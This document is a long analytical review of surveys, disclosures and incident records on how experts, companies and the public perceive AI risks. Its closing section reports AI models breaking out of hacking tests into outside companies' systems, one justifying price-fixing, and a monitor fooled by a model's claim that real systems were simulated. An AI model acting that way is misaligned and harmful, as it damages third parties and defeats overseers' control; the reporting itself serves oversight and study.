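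A much larger survey gives little support to the inference. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. According to its *FAQ*, respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. If ignorance were the main cause of unconcern, the difference should have been larger, although thinking about a subject isn't the same as reading technical work on it.

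Only one part of Field's study could show whether exposure to arguments about AI risk causes concern. In this experiment, each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading also can't show the effect of years of it.

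### The AI Impacts surveys and their critics

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the group's latest survey, from 2024, which also produced the 2054 estimate for solving a major mathematical problem. Most of the public argument has been about the 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that more than half of the researchers in that survey thought each of six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. DailyAI reports that the most common concern was deepfakes and other false information, at 86%, and that more than 70% were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion and about dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses. At least a third were concerned about each of the eleven scenarios listed.

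Newspapers paid more attention to extinction. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from other researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because many questions assumed a doomsday perspective, and some were premised on machines one day outperforming people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who support campaigns about existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, noted that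 the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers consider extinction a serious possibility, even if other surveys should cover other things. AI Impacts has since responded to the criticism that worried people were more likely to take part. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, it paid respondents, and about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also notes that the median was unchanged among people who had thought little about the subject.

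That last result is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it strengthens Dietterich's doubt that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. The wording of a question can also change such answers. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, since many of its respondents gave 10% or more, and someone who meant one in a million would be unlikely to write 10%. Even so, the 5% is better evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger than of how large it is.

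#### Worries in researchers' own words

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report an open-ended question put to 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 about what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values, which many people would count as the same worry.

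The 3% that O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to AI safety research doesn't contradict the 5% median from AI Impacts. Someone can put the chance of human extinction at 5%, with no date attached, and still worry more about a fake video in next month's election. With about eight billion people alive, that 5% would amount to 400 million expected deaths, so a person who gives the figure and ranks misinformation higher may not believe it. Or they may believe it but have never considered it when setting their priorities, which would be a blind spot.

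AI Impacts criticises this survey in turn for its low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4.3% of those invited, compared with about 14% for AI Impacts. At either rate, the people who replied could differ greatly from those who didn't.

### How the leaders of AI safety answered

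In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

These people were selected in several ways. They had found the risk serious enough to make it their career, the organisers had then chosen them as leaders, and they had agreed to publication. One critic complained that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them essays promoting those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. The survey is useful for learning what this community thinks, but the 25% can't serve as a better-informed standard for judging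 how much other people neglect the risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before it began. The professionals at the summit were less pessimistic than this self-selected, less expert audience. The two surveys worded their questions differently, and only the summit's had a deadline of 2100, but the comparison suggests that interest in the danger raises people's estimates at least as much as expertise does.

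Seventy-three percent of the leaders said the field should direct more effort at the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, they slightly favoured less effort on the danger of AI taking over. They may still consider an AI takeover the greater danger, since the question was about additional effort and that problem already receives a large share.

### Executives

The best-known surveys of executives are weak evidence about which AI risks they neglect. At a Yale University meeting in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, while 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried. The sample included only executives the university had invited, and they answered a single question on the subject, probably in seconds.

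Surveys by consultancies cover more people and more risks. When the consultancy McKinsey asked company managers in 2023 about the risks of generative AI, they most often named inaccurate output, followed by cybersecurity and intellectual property infringement. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and it asked about risks to the managers' own organisations, so the survey was unlikely to capture concerns about risks to everyone else.

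The World Economic Forum's survey is better for finding neglect because respondents rate risks over two time horizons. For its January 2025 report, more than 900 people from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the severity of 33 global risks. Harmful effects of AI ranked 31st over the next two years and sixth over the next ten, while misinformation ranked first over two years. Someone who expects a danger to be among the worst in ten years has noticed it and believes it is real, but may still put off acting until it ranks higher on the two-year list.

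Employees of frontier AI companies have expressed more alarm than these executives did. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. The petition does not show how common this view is among employees, because many thousands of them did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may have feared for their jobs.

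Working for an AI company doesn't seem to give people a very different view of AI's economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked AI company staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public the same questions. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, and forecasts varied much more within groups than between them. The survey didn't cover safety, where AI companies have more to lose from high estimates of risk.

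### Officials and the public

In 2022 and 2023, Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American policymakers, who have little say over frontier AI companies. The policymakers expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Their support for regulation had grown by the second survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT.

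Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. These respondents more closely resemble the officials who matter for catastrophic risk. Most put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the highest level they would personally accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the survey, reported that 85% wanted oversight in place before AI reached more dangerous capabilities. Only 28% were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of a rogue AI system built for hacking, while 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

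The foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a "gap between judgment and action", in which the practitioners surveyed know what they think but their institutions have not acted on it. That would be a failure at the last of the four points, where people accept a warning but do nothing. However, the report describes the respondents as ranging from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, so they are not quite the people who failed to act. They may speak more freely than serving officials, or may have changed their minds since leaving. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the survey. The foreword also suggests that a sample of more than 100 kept the results from leaning too far either way, but a larger sample doesn't correct a biased choice of whom to ask.

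The best comparison of experts with the public comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other adults in 2024. 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. But 56% of the public and only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, perhaps because few experts expected to lose their own jobs.

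O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain. They reported that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public, but both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list.

| Group | Source | Dangers that ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, choosing from scenarios | Grace and colleagues | Deepfakes and other false information |
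| AI researchers, in their own words | O'Donovan and colleagues | Malicious use, misuse, misinformation |
| British public | Office for National Statistics | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime |
| Company managers | McKinsey | Inaccuracy, cybersecurity, intellectual property |
| Local American officials | Hatz and colleagues | Surveillance, misinformation, polarisation |
| National security practitioners | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Faster and larger attacks on infrastructure |
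| AI safety leaders, on where to add effort | Summit on Existential Security | People using AI to seize power |

False or inaccurate information appears in most rows of the table, as one would expect if people judge risks by how easily they remember examples. But the surveys asked different questions, and respondents could not rank a risk first if their survey's list left it out. The table also omits national legislators and the heads of frontier AI companies, who have the most power over which risks get attention.

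Opinion may have shifted since most of these surveys. In the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a September poll on extinction, conducted soon after industry figures issued public warnings. Researchers may have moved the same way, since *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

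### The white male effect

American studies have repeatedly found that white men rate risks lower than other people do, a pattern known as the white male effect. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 hazards. White men's ratings were consistently the lowest, while those of non-white men and women were close together. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who rated risks as extremely low. They were better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents, and they trusted experts and institutions more. For example, if 70% of white men rated a hazard at 3 out of 4, like everyone else, and 30% rated it at 2, the average for white men would be 2.7.

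Biology doesn't explain this well, because a biological difference between the sexes should appear among non-white people too. Differences in knowledge don't explain it well either, because Richard Barke, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found in 1997 that women who were physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did.

Flynn and his colleagues suggested that white men see less danger because they more often control technologies and profit from them, and are less exposed to the harm. A 2011 study by Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid supports this. It found that native Swedish men and women, who are more equal than American men and women, rated risks about the same, while people with foreign backgrounds rated them higher. Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued in 2007 that identity matters more. In their survey of 1,800 Americans, white men's lower concern came mainly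 from those who valued hierarchy and individual freedom. These men may play down a danger when restrictions on it would threaten activities that give them status. A male AI researcher might therefore underrate AI's risks because he profits from the technology, or because he would feel diminished if society came to see his work as dangerous.

Most people in the field are men. They made up 81% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents and about nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited. AI Impacts found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Women would instead give higher estimates of catastrophic risk than men if the white male effect held for it.

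Gender predicts some other attitudes better. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to think it important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups of people. A field with more women might therefore pay more attention to discrimination and other unequal harms, without worrying more about extinction.

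Women were also about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to answer the AI Impacts survey, so they made up roughly 7% of respondents instead of 10%. Correcting for this would hardly change the median. The choice of conferences may distort the results more, if the people who care most about unequal harms publish at the ethics venues that Mitchell said the survey left out.

The surveys provide less evidence about race. AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and that those who did gave higher estimates of extinction risk. The higher estimates fit the white male effect, but they could equally reflect what people in different countries read and hear about AI.

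## Which AI risks are written about, and which harms are recorded

People who take surveys answer someone else's questions, but many also write about AI's dangers in their work. Developers describe their models' limits, researchers publish lists of risks, and companies warn their investors. Several public databases record harms that AI systems have caused. Experts may have a blind spot if they seldom write about a danger that often causes harm.

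### What developers and researchers write down

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared these kinds of records using Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists publish AI models. Developers can attach a "model card", a page that describes the model and may cover its risks. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, and 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, limitations, bias or misuse.

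Most of those sections, 54,448 of them, contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the site's blank template in place. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named at least one risk. Only 2,672 of these remained after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates, because developers often copied from each other. In October 2022, when the site was much smaller, 17% of cards had a risk section. Rao and colleagues suspect that the share fell because more developers now adapt existing models and reuse their descriptions.

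A missing risk section is weak evidence of a blind spot. A hobbyist who adapts a model to sort photographs of flowers has few risks to report, and a company may keep its risk analysis in internal documents.

Rao and colleagues then used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards and sort them into seven categories. They compared the results with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 43 lists by researchers and companies, and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

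| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two of the seven categories. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence of this is stronger for developers than for researchers. For example, the card for one video-generating model warned only that it "outputs realistic faces". It did not mention fraud, although the incident database includes a case in which swindlers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from Canadian immigrants.

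For researchers, the comparison is unsound because each risk appears once on a list, while every fraud that reaches the news can add another incident. Suppose a researcher lists fraud as one of ten risks, and fraud then causes half of all incidents. Its share of incidents would be five times its share of her list, even though she had identified the danger correctly.

Rao and colleagues call it a blind spot when researchers mention malicious use less than the recorded incidents would suggest, but forward-looking when researchers mention social and environmental harm more than the incidents would suggest. Their reason is that social and environmental harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. That may well be right, but if the incidents underrepresent these harms, they can't be a reliable standard for the other categories either.

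Catastrophic risk does not appear to dominate research, judging by counts of scientific papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that work on AI safety made up about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022. In 2025 Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed AI safety literature, most of it peer-reviewed, and found much work on practical problems in current systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model. But much of the research on catastrophic risk appears on websites and in company reports, so a count of journal articles would underestimate it.

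### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue if they are misled. Among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, the share that named AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these warnings match the harm that the companies' AI systems cause. For half of the 1,901 incidents they examined, no company involved had mentioned that type of risk either before or after the incident.

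In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet mentioned no such risk in its filings before or after.

| Type of harm | Share undisclosed, earlier | Share undisclosed, since 2024 |
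|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security holes | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discrimination and toxic content that harm a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm once it can cost them money. Someone rejected by a hiring program because of her race can sue, but a weakened press gives no individual grounds to sue. If they are right, the missing disclosures are not evidence of a blind spot, because a company's lawyers may have considered the harm and correctly decided that the law didn't require disclosure. The study measured what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so it can't show whether this explanation is correct.

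Companies seem to have learned little from their own incidents. After an incident involving a type of risk they had not disclosed, companies went on to disclose that risk in only 9% of cases. Instead, many companies added AI risks to their disclosures at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. The study could not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were still private during the period it covered.

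### *Gender Shades* and a failure nobody had measured

An incident can enter a database only after somebody has noticed it. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of programs by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared the errors by skin tone and sex. No program was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's was wrong 21% of the time for darker-skinned women, and the other two about 35%.

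Developers could miss this because the standard test sets contained few darker-skinned women. Suppose these women appear in 5 of every 100 test photographs, and a program misclassifies 35% of them but only 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 2.7% (0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1%), which looks excellent. Photographs of politicians are easy to find, so the companies could have gathered the evidence themselves. This was a blind spot unless their staff had run such a test and kept quiet about it.

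When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the next year, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17% for IBM, 4% for Megvii and under 2% for Microsoft. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 23%. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had publicly named may have improved for other reasons too, but the comparison suggests that publishing a measurement can correct this kind of blind spot quickly. Amazon disputed its result, saying the test did not reflect how its customers used the program.

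Even after facial recognition became more accurate, people disagreed about whether the police should use it at all. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software.

### What incident databases leave out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five conditions that a harm must meet to enter a public database. Somebody must be able to detect it and recognise that AI was responsible. A record of it must survive and reach a person who reports it, and the database must then pick up the report. Differences at each stage multiply, so a harm that is twice as likely as another to meet each condition is 32 times as likely (2⁵) to end up in the database.

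A driverless car that kills a pedestrian in San Francisco would easily meet all five conditions. The framework contrasts such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

Slow harms are also hard to record as incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes a gradual loss of critical thinking. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as another example. Every account in its data came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

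The number of news reports about an incident in the AI Incident Database is not a good measure of public interest. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident. One volunteer said they stopped when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time.

These databases therefore partly measure what journalists consider newsworthy. Vivid cases make news and are easy to remember, so a developer's worries may match the database only because both come from the same news coverage.

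#### Catastrophes that haven't happened

AI systems that pursue their own goals account for less than 1% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues studied. Judged by that share, almost any concern about losing control of AI looks excessive. Early signs of the danger may also be missing from incident records. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases are likely to miss cases of AI scheming, in which a system secretly works against its users' intentions, because most such cases are technical and kill nobody.

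The alternative is to judge a danger by its expected harm, its probability multiplied by the damage. Suppose a loss of control over AI would kill 100 million people.

| Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 90.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 99.9999% |

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year, the danger deserves far more attention than it gets, but if the chance is 1 in 10 million, faulty medical software may well deserve more attention than catastrophe does. A decade without a catastrophe is likely at either rate, so the incident record can hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates. People who judge by expected harm have to rely on theory, tests of current models and expert opinion, all of which are open to the biases that a record of events was supposed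 to avoid.

### Two opposite charges of blindness

Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already causing. Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, is among the best known. In Democracy Now!'s interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that technology leaders market their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable those products are. She also accused them of lobbying to regulate themselves so that courts can't hold them liable under existing laws. She called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

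The argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms is strong. Present harms have identifiable victims, such as Black patients whom a hospital program passed over, and regulators already know how to reduce many of these harms. Warnings of extinction often come from people who profit when AI sounds powerful, and a law about future superintelligence may cost them nothing today. Kroll and colleagues also made this argument in their paper on past disasters.

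Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argues that talk of extinction is convenient for them whether or not they believe it. The warnings may still be true, though, and Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen during the latest ones, which is not what someone marketing AI would want.

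*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but the paper argues that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. It also notes that companies have been very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from present harms.

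The opposite charge is that attention to present harms hides a possible catastrophe. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* objects to that editorial. Its title summarises the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously.

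Those who make this charge can point out that the usual ways of drawing attention to a danger all depend on victims. Journalists interview them, lawyers represent them and politicians want their votes. Extinction would have no victims until it was too late to prevent. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose harms for which nobody can make them pay, and extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to sue. Waiting for incidents before acting is a sensible way for a regulator to deal with discrimination, but it could not prevent extinction.

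Both charges could be true of different people. A chief executive may talk about superintelligence and overlook faults in her company's current product, while an official who handles complaints about that product may never consider what later versions could do. Work on one danger can also reduce the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present AI may make other existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-made disinformation had destroyed public trust in a government, that government would find it harder to manage an engineered pandemic.

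### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world but reject the idea of a coming superintelligence. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption takes longest, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, during which people can learn to keep AI under control.

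Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that help whether or not AI turns out to be normal, such as research that reduces uncertainty and measures that help society withstand shocks. If AI is normal, drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence could worsen familiar problems such as inequality. They have considered the case for catastrophic risk and give reasons for rejecting its main assumptions, so their position is an honest disagreement rather than a blind spot. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that they object to aggressive safety laws, such as a bill on frontier AI that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but not to laws against present harms.

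Critics doubt that adoption will be slow where mistakes are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" soon after an untested update went live in July 2025. That is a poor counterexample, because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about tasks with serious consequences, such as those of medical devices, which regulators already supervise. *AI is not normal technology* makes the stronger criticism that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about how well AI can forecast events and persuade people have failed or soon will.

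The essay allows for AI far more advanced than that of 2025, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute its central argument. Slow adoption also fits the finding that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or growth. The argument would fail if a system could do great harm before it was widely adopted, for example by helping one person make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another, which applies to them as well as to their critics.

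### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Both charges of distraction assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or how serious various outcomes would be.

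In February 2024, the items about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as expected. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In May 2024, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. When they repeated the question in June with 4,800 people, the drop did not recur.

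Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction is fair. But participants read only a few short items, and in the published ratings they could call every danger serious. If they had been asked to divide $100 between two campaigns, they could have given more to one only by giving less to the other.

#### The finite pool of worry

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear displaces an old one. Some researchers found that concern about climate change fell after the recession of 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a stronger test because it gave almost everyone something new to fear within weeks.

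Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they considered climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Even under lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% for COVID-19.

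Public discussion did change. The share of British tweets that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began. The pandemic may not explain the whole drop, because there were large climate protests in 2019.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Other studies disagree, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. People can worry about several things at once but read about only one at a time, which may be why attention seems more limited than worry.

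#### From the public to budgets and hearings

Results from the public may not apply to decision-makers. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change*, surveyed the heads of 605 small and medium-sized companies in Wuhan before and during the pandemic. The heads' average rating of climate risk rose from 3.57 to 4.03 on a five-point scale between October 2019 and April 2020. Zhang and Liu present this as a change in companies' behaviour too, but they asked about habits such as taking shorter showers and did not measure what the companies spent.

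People can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but an inspector who spends Tuesday on pathogens can't spend it on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding and regulators' attention. Even these resources are fixed only for a time, because a frightening danger may bring in new money. For example, a parliamentary committee might spend four days a year on AI, three of them on present harms. After a scare about extinction, it might spend ten days, four of them on present harms, which is a smaller share but one more day.

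| | Before the scare | After the scare |
|---|---|---|
| Days on present harms | 3 | 4 |
| Days on catastrophic risk | 1 | 6 |
| Present harms as a share of AI days | 75% | 40% |

The committee now spends more time on present harms, but a critic who looked only at the shares would conclude that catastrophe had crowded them out. The six extra days came from other subjects, such as farming. To find out whether attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms, researchers would need to track the total number of hearings, grants and inspectors over time, as well as how they are divided among risks.

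Legislators can sometimes deal with both kinds of danger at once. When California's governor vetoed the frontier AI bill in September 2024, his office said he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes and digital copies of actors. It is not known how many there would have been without the long fight over the vetoed bill.

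## Case reports from AI companies and governments

Incident databases record what went wrong, but seldom who knew about the danger beforehand. Several documents from 2026 do, because AI companies published accounts of their own failures, let outsiders examine internal figures, or argued in public with former staff. These documents show where particular warnings failed, though nearly all of them come from people with a stake in how the events are judged.

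### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither its staff nor the firm that built the tests had realised that this was false. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed one in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout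 by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic had held some of the evidence for about three months. The incidents occurred in only six of the 141,006 test runs it searched, so an employee who read 1,000 runs at random had about a 4% chance of seeing one. But an automated search found them within a day once somebody thought to run it. Nobody seems to have gained from leaving the records unread, so a blind spot explains the delay better than self-interest.

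In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic came across a set that the first search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated real systems as part of a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with clearer signs that the systems were real. One model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped in the original test by luck.

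Anthropic now accepts that its July interpretation relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, and blames its wish to publish quickly. Motivated reasoning may also have contributed, since a badly configured test is easier to fix and less embarrassing than a reckless model. But the company publicly corrected itself about six weeks later, which would not be expected from self-interest alone. One of Anthropic's automated monitors made a similar mistake. When the company tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor treated the model's explanation that the systems were simulated as true and raised no alarm.

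Anthropic had seen no sign of behaviour this serious in its pre-release checks. The company had already reported milder examples, such as a model that justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But it had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was a simulation with signs that it was real.

Anthropic overlooked another fault for longer. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

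### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

AI models that speed up AI research leave people less time to make each new model safe, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this threshold between its two 2026 risk reports. Barkett and colleagues propose tracking this kind of change for signs of drift.

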